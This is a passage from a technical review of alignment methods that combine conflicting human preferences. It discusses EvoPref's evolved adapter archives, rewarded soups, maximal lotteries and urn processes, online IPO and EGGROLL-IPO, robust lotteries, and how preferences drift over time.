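How much this matters depends on whether it is acceptable to choose between models at random. Serving Models 2 and 4 at random, half the time each, gives average approval of 0.45 from the R panel and 0.60 from the G panel, both better than Model 3's. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. For a class of sequential decision problems, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that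 the best trade-off needs a mixture of no more deterministic policies than there are objectives.

A language model that samples its answers is already a random policy, so the dip matters little if only average approval counts. But a user who gets a refusal one day and a long debate the next might reasonably prefer Model 3.

### How EvoPref works

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, applied multi-objective selection to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They froze the model's weights and evolved a population of 32 rank-16 LoRA adapters for 50 generations. Each generation goes as follows:

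1. Every adapter answers the same 256 prompts from HH-RLHF. A reward model scores helpfulness, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scores harmlessness. The honesty score is accuracy on 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.
2. Each adapter goes to its cell in a 10 × 10 × 10 archive. For example, scores of 0.87, 0.74 and 0.52 lead to cell (8, 7, 5). The adapter enters if the cell is empty or if it dominates the occupant.
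3. NSGA-II ranks the population. Parents are the winners of two-way contests, which go to the adapter with the better rank or, if the ranks are equal, the larger crowding distance.
4. Random noise turns the parents into 32 offspring. With a probability of 30%, the algorithm also crosses an offspring with an adapter from the archive.

Every ten generations, EvoPref increases the noise by 20% if more than a fifth of the offspring improved on their parents. If fewer did, it reduces the noise by about 5%. A full run scores 1,600 adapters on about 410,000 responses, plus 160,000 answers to TruthfulQA questions.

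The crossover step has an odd property. An adapter changes a weight matrix by $BA$, the product of its two thin matrices. Averaging two such products could double the rank, so EvoPref averages the factors separately, with a random share $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying out the child's factors gives

$$B'A'=\gamma^2B_1A_1+(1-\gamma)^2B_2A_2+\gamma(1-\gamma)(B_1A_2+B_2A_1).$$

At $\gamma=0.5$, the child keeps a quarter of each parent's change, and the remaining terms pair one parent's $B$ with the other's $A$. These terms can cancel a change that both parents share. For example, if each factor is a single number, parents with $A=B=1$ and $A=B=-1$ both change the weight by 1, but their child has $A=B=0$ and changes nothing. Crossover still helped overall, since coverage fell from 82.5% to 79.0% without it.

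### What did EvoPref achieve?

Guo and colleagues ran each method 30 times, with the same adapter configuration and 48 GPU-hours per method. Their gradient baselines included DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and ORPO, a related method that does not use a reference model. CMA-ES maximised a weighted sum of the three scores. MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are multi-objective evolutionary algorithms with other selection rules.

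The main measure, preference coverage, is the share of 50 clusters of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%. The collapse rate is the share of prompts that get responses with more than 90% template similarity. RewardBench is a general test of preference judgements. The figures are medians.

| Method | Coverage | Collapse rate | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% | 74.9% |
| Random search | 68.8% | – | 71.3% |
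| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% | 75.0% |
| CMA-ES | 72.5% | 18.1% | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | 76.9% | 15.5% | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 14.1% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% | 75.5% |

EvoPref's coverage is 12.5 points higher than ORPO's, and its collapse rate is just over half of ORPO's. Their RewardBench scores are nearly equal, with interquartile ranges that overlap almost completely. The single adapter that did best on safety scored 74.8%, just below DPO.

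The final archives held 187 adapters on average. About a third leaned towards helpfulness, slightly fewer towards harmlessness, and the rest were balanced. Helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67, so the two traded off against each other.

Coverage fell to 70.0% without crowding distance and to 71.2% without the archive. A population of 8 reached 75.1%. A population of 64 reached 84.2%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over a population of 32.

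### Does the archive hold different interpretations?

EvoPref's objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and none represents a group of people. An adapter that refuses and one that gives both sides would probably differ in helpfulness, so both might survive. But an adapter that follows G and one that follows B could easily get the same three scores. They would then share a cell, so the archive would keep only one. EvoPref preserves trade-offs between a developer's criteria, which may or may not match the ways people interpret a principle.

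The coverage measure has a similar problem. Accuracy here probably means agreement with the preferred response in the data. Suppose 70% of the labels in a cluster favour balanced answers and 30% favour refusals. By that definition, a model that always sides with the majority is 70% accurate and covers the cluster, but one that always sides with the minority is 30% accurate and doesn't. A single model could therefore cover all 50 clusters without ever giving the response a minority prefers.

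DPO and ORPO each produce one model, but EvoPref produces more than a hundred, and Guo and colleagues also do not explain how they combined the adapters' results to calculate the archive's coverage. They set the 60% threshold so that a model guessing at random would pass a given cluster less than 5% of the time. If a cluster counts as covered when any adapter passes, 187 independent guessers with a 5% chance each would cover almost every cluster. If the figure is an average over adapters, it describes a typical adapter and gives little information about the range of the archive.

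The reported coverage figures don't quite fit the definition either. With 50 clusters, coverage in one run has to be a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 runs has to be a whole percentage, but DPO's is 67.1% and EvoPref's is 82.5%. Each run's figure might itself be an average over repeated samples, but the paper mentions no such step.

The ablations support EvoPref. Without crowding distance, EvoPref still produced an archive, but its coverage was no better than ORPO's, so the number of models can't explain the whole gain. SMS-EMOA is also a fairer comparison than DPO because it too maintains a population, and EvoPref beat it by 4.3 points. The paper is decent evidence that selecting for diversity matters within evolutionary search, but much weaker evidence that evolution preserves more views than gradient-based training does.

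Random search makes the comparison with DPO harder to interpret. It tries random adapters and keeps the one with the best weighted score, so its output is probably close to the original model's. Yet its coverage was 1.7 points higher than DPO's. Perhaps DPO narrowed the model, as the theory of preference collapse predicts, or perhaps coverage isn't a good measure of alignment. Coverage for Mistral without an adapter would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give it.

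The methods also used different training signals. DPO and ORPO trained on the HH-RLHF labels, whereas EvoPref took only prompts from that dataset and got its scores from the reward model, Llama Guard and TruthfulQA. The final tests reused Llama Guard and included all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 100 of which had already counted towards EvoPref's fitness scores. EvoPref beat ORPO on TruthfulQA by 1.8 points, or about 15 questions, and improvement on those 100 questions alone could account for the difference.

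The paper's theoretical support contains an error. Guo and colleagues estimate the share of preference modes (distinct ways of satisfying some of the preferences) that the archive should find as

$$1-e^{-\mu T/(g^m c)},$$

where $\mu=32$ is the population size, $T=50$ the number of generations, $g^m=1{,}000$ the number of cells and $c\approx4$ the number of cells per mode. They report a prediction of about 0.80, close to the measured coverage. The exponent is actually $-1{,}600/4{,}000=-0.4$, which gives 0.33. Leaving out $c$ gives 0.80.

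The formula also seems to have $c$ in the wrong place. A mode that occupies more cells should be easier to find, so $c$ should multiply the exponent. The prediction would then be 99.8%. None of this invalidates the measured results, but the theory doesn't confirm them.

### The missing baseline

A fairer test would compare the archive with several DPO models, each trained for a different group. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis by EvoPref's lead author, comes closer to this. It describes another version of EvoPref, which uses Llama-3-8B, runs for 200 generations and has only two objectives. These are the average reward and the distance between an adapter's behaviour and that of its nearest neighbour. The thesis measures coverage as the share of cells filled in a 75-cell grid of behaviours.

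| Method | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7% | 0.88 |
| 28 DPO models with different random seeds | 54.3% | 0.86 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 63.8% | 0.85 |
| Group DPO | 68.4% | 0.84 |
| EvoPref | 81.7% | 0.83 |

Training 28 DPO models on the same data, with only the random seeds differing, closed 42% of the gap between a single DPO model and EvoPref. Group DPO closed 72%. Guo doesn't describe Group DPO alongside the result, but it is presumably a form of DPO that takes group membership into account. The thesis calls multi-objective RLHF the strongest non-evolutionary baseline and reports that EvoPref beats it by 17.9 points, but EvoPref beats Group DPO by only 13.3.

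EvoPref also had an advantage over DPO in this test. One of its objectives, which DPO lacked, rewarded adapters for behaving differently from each other, and the test measured how widely their behaviour was spread.

These baselines do not include a set of DPO models trained separately on labels from people who favour R, G and B. To train such a set, the developer has to know something about who gave which label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods cannot use anonymous labels to estimate how much annotators differ, but that linking two labels to the same person is enough.

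With such data, a developer could copy the approach in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), which includes an option to train each ensemble member on one annotator's labels. If the groups are unknown, EM-DPO can estimate them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this step to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one.

### Rewarded soups

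Gradient training can also produce a whole range of models cheaply. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average their weights:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_1+\lambda\,\theta_2.$$

Moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gradually shifts the model from one reward to the other without more training. With three trained copies and steps of 10%, a developer gets 66 mixtures. Training a separate model for each weighted sum of the rewards would take more compute.

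Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The soups needed only two training runs and did about as well as the separate runs. The researchers measured how far each front fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, the soups scored 0.367 and the separate runs 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups were slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

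The method works because copies fine-tuned from the same model tend to keep similar weights, and averaging the weights of similar models has roughly the same effect as averaging their predictions. Rame and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best possible trade-offs, but their proof covers only a simplified setting.

Soups also work with DPO. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) combines separately trained DPO updates to control how helpful and how wordy a model is. This generally gave a wider and smoother range of trade-offs than training with DPO on mixed data, which yields a single trade-off per run.

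Guo and colleagues argue that soups can reach only the convex parts of a Pareto front, whereas EvoPref can also find compromises in the non-convex parts. They did not run soups as a baseline, so this claim is untested. It also seems too strong. A model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so averaging weights is not subject to the same limit as averaging rewards. EvoPref's own crossover is also a kind of weight averaging.

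A more serious worry is that R and G demand opposite answers to the same question, whereas a summary can be both complete and accurate. If averaging weights approximates averaging predictions, a mixture halfway between a refusing model and a balancing one might refuse at random about half the time, which would not reproduce Model 3. The developer would still have the two original models, each trained for its own reading.

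### Can one model cover more answers?

Several models may be unnecessary if a single model can produce several good answers. In maths, ES-trained models tend to do this better than GRPO-trained ones.

Hayes and colleagues used three maths benchmarks to compare which problems Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved before and after training. After training with ES, it solved 84 problems that the original model had failed, and failed 24 that the original had solved. A public version that another team had trained with reinforcement learning gained 52 problems and lost 106. In more than a quarter of those 106 problems, the model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The teams' training setups may have differed, so the optimiser might not explain the whole gap.

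Ba and colleagues matched the compute and found a similar pattern. Models trained with GRPO on grade-school maths did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, while those trained with ES did so in 5.

They also prove that a set of different models is at least as likely to produce a correct solution as a single model with the same average success rate, given the same total number of samples. This result applies to archives. For example, if one model solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, one answer from each will include a correct solution with probability $1-0.1\times0.9=91\%$. For two answers from a single model that is right 50% of the time, the probability is only 75%.

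A user who sees one randomly chosen answer gains nothing from this, because that answer has a 50% chance of being correct in both cases. The extra coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. In maths, a checker can do that, or a vote among the model's own answers. Hayes and colleagues found that ES also overtook reinforcement learning under voting as the number of answers grew. Contested questions have no such checker, and a vote would almost always return the model's most common reading. For example, a model that balances 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time would almost always balance after a vote over many answers.

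### Who chooses the model?

Keeping several models adds little storage or delay. The 28 adapters in Guo's thesis total 2.6% of the base model's size, and switching between them adds about 8% to response time. Choosing between them is harder, and Guo suggests using a profile of the user, a classifier that reads the prompt, or a weighted blend of adapters.

A classifier that sees only the prompt can't resolve a disagreement between users. If two people type the same question about carbon taxes but want different answers, the classifier will send both to the same adapter. It could still be useful for sending dangerous requests to a more cautious adapter.

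A user profile could separate the two people, but it has to be accurate. Suppose 60% of users want balanced answers and 40% want refusals. A single model that always gives balanced answers satisfies the 60% and none of the 40%. A system that identifies each user's preference correctly 70% of the time satisfies 70% of both groups. At 60% accuracy, it satisfies no more people overall than the single model, though it fails both groups at the same rate. With a 90/10 split, the system must be more than 90% accurate to satisfy more people than the single model.

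Profiling also means guessing people's politics and telling them what they probably want to hear. Timoneda found that GPT already moved towards the user's view on abortion, and an adapter chosen by profile could do the same by design. Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and worsen polarisation. They favour personalisation within limits, possibly set by models whose rewards somebody has carefully inspected. Guo and colleagues likewise advise developers to inspect archive members before deployment, because the search might find harmful behaviour. Inspection is manageable with three models, but a typical EvoPref run leaves 187 to check.

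Users could choose for themselves if they understood the options. "Refuses", "gives both sides" and "reports the evidence" are clear enough to put in a menu. An adapter from cell (8, 7, 5) comes with three scores and no description, so somebody would first have to work out how it treats a disputed question.

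## Can evolutionary selection combine conflicting judgements fairly?

With an archive, nobody has to choose between readings until somebody picks a model. If one model has to answer everyone, the developer needs a rule that turns conflicting votes into a single pattern of behaviour. Ranking answers by their average success is a poor rule because it can pass over the majority's first choice, as it did with the five annotators. It also can't separate the options in a majority cycle. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers an alternative called a maximal lottery, which a simple process of mutation and selection can find.

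### What is a maximal lottery?

The definition starts from the matrix of majority margins, $M$. Its entry $M(x,y)$ is the share of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. In the majority cycle over refusing (R), giving both sides equal space (G) and reporting the evidence (B), each pairwise majority is two thirds, so every margin is a third in one direction or the other:

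| | Against R | Against G | Against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| G | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| B | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

A lottery $p$ gives each option a probability. It is maximal if it does not lose on average to any single option:

$$\sum_x p_x\,M(x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every option } y.$$

In the cycle, the condition against R is $(p_B-p_G)/3\ge0$, so B must be at least as likely as G. The condition against G requires R to be at least as likely as B, and the one against B requires G to be at least as likely as R. All three conditions hold only if each option has probability one third.

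A maximal lottery always exists, because finding one is equivalent to solving a game in which two players each name an option and the winner collects the majority margin. It is also unique whenever the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent (Brandl and Brandt, 2026, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*). If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1, so the five annotators would always get B.

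A Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, gives all three options in the cycle the same reward, because each wins half of its comparisons overall. DPO then multiplies every reference probability by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the reference model refuses 70% of the time, gives both sides 20% of the time and reports the evidence 10% of the time, the trained model does the same for any value of $\beta$.

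Maximal lotteries also handle paraphrases better than the Borda count does, which is useful because a language model can word the same answer in thousands of ways. Suppose the developer's dataset contains two versions of G. R now beats two of its three rivals, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 56%. B loses to both versions of G, so its average falls to 44%. The Borda count would put R first, although nobody's opinion has changed. The maximal lottery still gives R and B a probability of one third each and splits the remaining third between the two versions of G.

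None of this makes the lottery proportional. Suppose the three groups in the cycle are unequal, with 40% ranking the options R > G > B, 35% ranking them G > B > R, and 25% ranking them B > R > G. R beats G by 30 percentage points, G beats B by 50, and B beats R by 20. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so R gets 50%, B gets 30% and G gets 20%. G is therefore chosen less often than B, even though more people rank it first.

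With two options, a maximal lottery mixes them only when the vote is exactly tied. Otherwise it gives the majority's answer every time, whether the split is 60/40 or 51/49. Anyone who thinks fairness means that a 40% minority should sometimes get its preferred answer will find a maximal lottery harsher than DPO with $\beta=1$.

### Selection in an urn

Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a way to approximate a maximal lottery without calculating it or asking anyone for a full ranking. It needs an urn of $N$ balls, each labelled with an option. One round goes as follows:

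1. With a small probability $r$, the mutation rate, relabel one random ball with a random option and end the round.
2. Otherwise, draw two balls at random and ask a randomly chosen voter which of the two options they prefer. That option wins the round.
3. Give the losing ball the winner's label and put both balls back.

The table shows one possible start with six balls and voters from the majority cycle.

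| Round | Draw | Voter's ranking | Result | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | R and G | G, B, R | G wins | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | G and B | R, G, B | G wins | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | R and G | B, R, G | R wins | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | G and G | Any | No change | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Mutation | – | A G ball becomes B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | R and B | G, B, R | B wins | 1 | 2 | 3 |

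To see where this leads, let $p_R$, $p_G$ and $p_B$ be the shares of balls with each label. An R ball meets a G ball with probability $2p_Rp_G$. R wins two thirds of these contests and loses one third, for an average gain of a third of a ball. Against B, it loses a third of a ball on average. In a round without mutation, the expected change in the number of R balls is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,p_R\,(p_G-p_B).$$

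R spreads when G is more common than B. R's growth then helps B, and B's growth helps G. The selection pressure disappears only when all three have equal shares, which is the maximal lottery.

Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, to describe species whose success depends on which other species they meet. In ordinary evolution strategies (ES), by contrast, a candidate's fitness score does not depend on how common its rivals are.

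That dependence separates the urn from the Borda count. Brandl and Brandt point out that if the urn starts with equal numbers of each label and nobody relabels a ball, options win in proportion to their Borda scores. With the five annotators, R would win 42% of rounds, B 38% and G 20%. R does well because it always beats G. Once voters relabel the losers, G becomes rare and R seldom meets it. B beats both others by 60 to 40, so its share tends to grow until nearly all the balls are labelled B.

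Brandl and Brandt prove that this works in general. Choose a distance $\delta$ from the maximal lottery and a share of rounds $\tau$ in which the urn may be further away than that. For every small enough mutation rate, there is an urn size above which

$$\Pr\left(\lim_{n\to\infty}s_n\ge1-\tau\right)=1,$$

where $s_n$ is the share of the first $n$ rounds in which the urn is within $\delta$ of a maximal lottery. The starting contents of the urn make no difference. The winners of the rounds, taken together, also end up close to the lottery.

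The effort varied greatly across Brandl and Brandt's simulations. In one, 900 voters had a Condorcet winner that two thirds of them preferred to each alternative, and the urn held 50 balls. From round 177 to the end at round 1,000, the Condorcet winner held at least 45 of the balls in all but three rounds. Only 160 people had voted by round 177. For a majority cycle with the same margins as the one over R, G and B, they used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds. Every ball started with the same label, and the urn moved close to a third of each label and stayed near that mix most of the time.

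### Mutation, turnover and strategic voting

Without mutation, an option can never return once its last ball is relabelled, because nobody can draw it. Random fluctuations in a finite urn will eventually eliminate every option but one, even in a perfectly balanced cycle, and the remaining option will then always win.

A close approximation needs rare mutations and many balls. If the mutation rate is too low for the size of the urn, one label takes over for a long time until a mutation eventually allows another to replace it. If the rate is too high, the random relabelling outweighs the votes and pulls every option towards an equal share.

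The urn adapts well to a changing electorate because it keeps no record of past votes. New voters influence it as soon as they are asked, people who leave stop influencing it, and people who change their minds answer differently next time. The theorem holds for any starting urn, so today's urn is a valid starting point for tomorrow's voters. But the urn needs enough rounds to adjust to the current voters, and until then it will produce winners that they would reject.

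Voters can also manipulate the process. With only two options in each round, a voter who cares only about the current round should answer honestly, but one who cares about later rounds may do better by lying. Suppose the people who rank the options R, G, B value them at 10, 8 and 0. In the balanced cycle, the honest lottery gives them an average of 6. If they all claim to prefer G to R, they get 8, because G then beats both alternatives by two to one and becomes the apparent Condorcet winner.

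### From balls to a model

No urn could hold a ball for every response to every prompt, so *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) replaces the urn with a small neural network that takes a description of a user and outputs a number of balls for each option. In each round, the program samples two options in proportion to those numbers, asks the user to choose, and trains the network to output the updated numbers. The method keeps the urn's selection rule but uses gradient descent to change the network's weights.

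Heymann tested this on simulated users, represented as points on a plane, who preferred whichever option was nearest. The final network tied with the exact maximal lottery for each user's part of the plane, winning 50% of comparisons, and beat the Borda winner in 62% to 78%. When preferences were cyclic, the network's output kept circling the lottery, so Heymann trained a second network to reproduce its average over time. The test confirms that a network can replace the urn when there are a few fixed options, a much simpler setting than open-ended text.

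Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried maximal lotteries on a language model. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using the same simulated labels for both. They trained one with RLHF and the other with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a gradient method in which a model improves by competing against its own responses.

| Simulated voters | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
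| Five annotators, three colours | Almost always red | Almost always blue, the Condorcet winner |
| The same five without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Majority cycle | Always one colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the calculation, equal rewards leave the reference model unchanged. RLHF's result for the cycle differs because the 2,048 random labels do not balance perfectly, which gives one colour a slightly higher reward. If the KL penalty is weak, even a small lead can shift the model strongly towards that colour. With $\beta=0.01$, for example, a lead of 0.05 in reward multiplies the odds by about 150.

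The experiment supports the choice of objective, at least for one prompt with one-word answers. It provides little evidence about evolutionary selection, since both copies of the model were trained with gradients.

### Reaching the lottery with gradients

SPO belongs to a family of methods known as Nash learning from human feedback. They treat alignment as a game between two models, in which each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat on average:

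$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery, as long as indifferent people choose at random.

The online version of identity preference optimisation (IPO) has nearly the same target. Offline IPO learns from comparisons between responses from a fixed source. Online IPO draws both responses from the current model, so the opposition changes as the model does. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that its average update is the same as that of self-play in this game with a KL penalty added. Training can stop only at a model that satisfies

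$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the chance that a person prefers $y$ to a fresh response from the same model.

This changes the result for the five annotators. Offline IPO favoured R, but solving the online equation with the same even reference model and $\tau=0.1$ gives B 64%, R 31% and G 5%. As in the urn, this happens because R gets less credit for beating G as the model gives G less often.

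Training DPO online does not give it this property. With two options, online DPO and online IPO have the same optimum only if people are evenly split between the options.

The reference model still influences the result because online IPO keeps the KL penalty. In the balanced cycle, with a reference model that gives R, G and B 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, online IPO with $\tau=0.1$ ends at 62%, 12% and 26%. With $\tau=0.01$, all three shares are within four percentage points of a third. A developer who wants something close to the maximal lottery therefore needs a weak penalty.

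Unfortunately, a weak penalty can stop training from settling. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied what happens when a developer repeatedly collects comparisons of the current model's responses, runs IPO to completion and starts again. For a balanced cycle with an even, fixed reference model, they prove that the model swings between the options indefinitely if

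$$\frac{a^2}{3\tau^2}>1,$$

where $a$ is the majority's excess over one half. In the cycle over R, G and B, $a=1/6$, so the swings start when $\tau$ falls below about 0.096. If the developer also replaces the reference model with the latest model after every round, the cycle is unstable for any $\tau$.

Chen and colleagues saw such swings in simulations with four responses per prompt, based on human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. They used 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 in which the responses had a consistent order. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, which makes cycles more likely, so these counts are not an estimate of how common cycles are.

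Updating the model only part of the way before collecting new comparisons avoids the swings. Taking some of the responses from a fixed source also helps, but the result then depends partly on which responses the developer compares, as it does with the Borda count.

Online IPO has also done well in ordinary use. On a news summarisation task, PaLM 2 rated the summaries of a 770-million-parameter model trained with online IPO above those of one trained with online DPO 61% of the time, and above those from standard reinforcement learning 79% of the time. Because the training labels came from one preference model, these results are evidence about average quality but don't show how the method treats disagreement.

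### Reaching the lottery with evolution

In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues use the online IPO loss as the fitness score in EGGROLL, the form of ES that perturbs models with low-rank noise. Their motivation is political as well as technical. AI companies align models to their own documents, and gradient training makes it hard to do otherwise because the computers must constantly exchange very large arrays of numbers. With EGGROLL, each worker only has to report one number, the fitness of its candidate, so many people could train a model together, each contributing computing power, prompts and preferences.

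The score people report determines how the system combines their views. The obvious choice is +1 if a person prefers the candidate's response to a comparison response and −1 if they don't. An answer's fitness, averaged over many people, is then its average majority margin against the comparison responses. If these are an even mix of the alternatives, this is a rescaled Borda count. For the five annotators, R's average fitness would be +0.4, B's +0.2 and G's −0.6, so evolution in a decentralised system with this score would favour R, even though everyone took part and most of them put B first.

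Online IPO fitness replaces the ±1 with the negative of the squared loss. For a pair of responses from the current model, a worker records which one a person prefers and calculates how far the candidate leans towards it, relative to the reference model. The fitness falls with the squared distance between this lean, $h$, and the target of $1/(2\tau)$:

$$F=-\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

This fitness is still a single number, but improving it on average leads towards the maximal lottery. One condition is that the pairs come from the current parent model. If each candidate generated its own pairs, it could also raise its fitness by changing which comparisons took place, and the search would have a different goal from online IPO.

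Lamerton and colleagues compared the two fitness scores in three controlled experiments, and online IPO fitness did better than ±1 fitness in all three. The first experiment used cyclic preferences. The second tested whether an irrelevant alternative changes the choice between two others, as green did for the RLHF model. The third tested convergence on whole sequences of text instead of single choices.

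Both sides of each comparison used EGGROLL, so the gain came from the loss, not from evolution. Maura-Rivero and colleagues had already found much the same pattern with gradient methods. Training one model with gradients and another with EGGROLL, both on the online IPO loss and the same votes, would isolate the contribution of evolution. In theory, both methods should optimise towards the same lottery, and it would be useful to measure how many votes each needs and how much each damages the model's other abilities.

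ES has to score so many responses that collecting enough votes could be a serious obstacle. A model could predict people's votes instead, but this would bring back the central component that a decentralised system is meant to avoid.

The main advantage of evolution here is therefore that workers exchange little data. This helps if the participants are scattered and have ordinary internet connections. A company that already has everyone's votes in one place could reach the same lottery with gradients.

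### Is it fair to answer at random?

A model that follows the lottery in a majority cycle might refuse to discuss carbon taxes with one user and summarise the evidence for the next. The same user might get both responses on different days. People who expect an assistant to apply its principles consistently could reasonably call this arbitrary.

In a cycle, every fixed answer is arbitrary too. If the model always refuses, two thirds of people would rather it reported the evidence. If it always reports the evidence, two thirds would rather it gave both sides. More generally, Brandl and Brandt prove that no rule that names winners without using probabilities can both ignore duplicate options and ensure that an outcome two groups of voters would each choose separately remains a choice when the groups merge. Maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions.

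The randomness is also less troubling than an answer that depends on who is asking, as GPT's answer on abortion does. A lottery gives conservative and liberal users the same chance of getting each answer.

But a user who sees one answer may not realise that the model could have given another. This matters more for questions about medicine or the law than for favourite colours, because people act on the answers. A developer could reduce the problem by drawing one answer for everyone and keeping it for a month, since Brandl and Brandt note that the draws don't have to happen at the same rate as the voting. Everyone would then get the same answer at any given time, though two thirds of them would prefer a particular alternative throughout the month.

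For most contested questions, the randomness may never arise. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, and the objection is then that the minority gets nothing. A maximal lottery therefore doesn't achieve what Wu and Bodhwani call distributional pluralism, in which answers match how common each view is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* criticises Nash learning and other standard methods for favouring widely held opinions. It proposes using the comparisons to estimate the range of possible population shares, and giving each group influence in proportion to its size.

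Proportional answers make sense when every group's preferred answer is acceptable and people mainly want to be represented. If one of the answers is harmful or false, it is hard to defend giving it 40% of the time because 40% of people like it. A rule that follows the majority then does better, as long as the majority is right.

### Whose votes count?

A maximal lottery can change sharply when the electorate changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer Model 1 to each of the others by 60 points. Among Spanish speakers, Model 1 beats Model 2, Model 2 beats Model 3 and Model 3 beats Model 1, each by 60 points.

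If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, Model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets 100%. If they cast 49%, the combined votes form a cycle, and Models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each while Model 2 gets 1%. A two-point change in who votes roughly halves Model 1's share, even though nobody changes their mind. The same change would barely affect DPO with a moderate $\beta$.

Khalaf and colleagues found real disagreements of this kind on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. They grouped votes by prompt language. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups drawn at random disagreed 42% to 47% of the time about which model was better. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the favourite overall, which did noticeably worse in some languages.

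Their remedy is a robust lottery, which assumes that the true mix of groups may differ from the one in the data. It chooses the probabilities that do best under the worst mix within a set distance $\rho$:

$$\max_p\;\min_{w}\;\min_y\;\sum_x p_x\,M_w(x,y),$$

where $M_w$ is the margin matrix when the groups have weights $w$. On LMArena, allowing for any mix of languages spread the probability over four models. It raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between the win rates on the votes used to build the lottery and on new votes also fell, from about 6% to 2%.

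The choice of $\rho$ affects how much influence minorities have. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer G and 40% always prefer R. If the weights can move by up to 10 points, the robust lottery still picks G every time. At 20 points, it picks G 75% of the time and R 25%. If any mix of weights is possible, it picks each option half the time, and it would do the same if only 1% of voters preferred R. A developer can get almost any outcome between majority rule and equal treatment of groups by adjusting $\rho$, so its value needs a public justification.

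Khalaf and colleagues grouped people by language because it was the only identifier in the LMArena data, but a lottery that is robust across languages may still neglect a religious minority within each of them. The urn has a similar weakness because its theorem assumes that every voter is equally likely to be asked, whereas on an open website the most frequent visitors would be asked most often. In a decentralised system like the one Lamerton and colleagues propose, people who contribute more computing power could get more votes unless the organisers limit each person's influence.

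*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose their members by a lottery with demographic quotas. One version trains only on the preferences of a single panel drawn by such a lottery. The other keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of being selected. Both versions train the model with DPO, but the same panels could vote in an urn or supply the fitness scores for EGGROLL. Whoever runs the lottery still has to decide which characteristics get quotas.

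## Which methods keep up when preferences change?

Even a carefully drawn panel represents opinion only at the time it votes. As a developer adds new preference pairs to old ones, the dataset accumulates judgements that the annotators might no longer make. A gradient method can give old labels less weight, while an evolutionary method can keep alternative models available. How well each works depends on the kind of change in preferences.

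### Drift, shifts and returns

Preferences can drift gradually. On carbon taxes, for instance, one user in a hundred might switch each month from preferring refusals to preferring balanced answers. Preferences can also shift suddenly, perhaps because newspapers report that a popular model fabricated emissions figures. Or they can recur, if people want strict balance before every election and a summary of the evidence in between.

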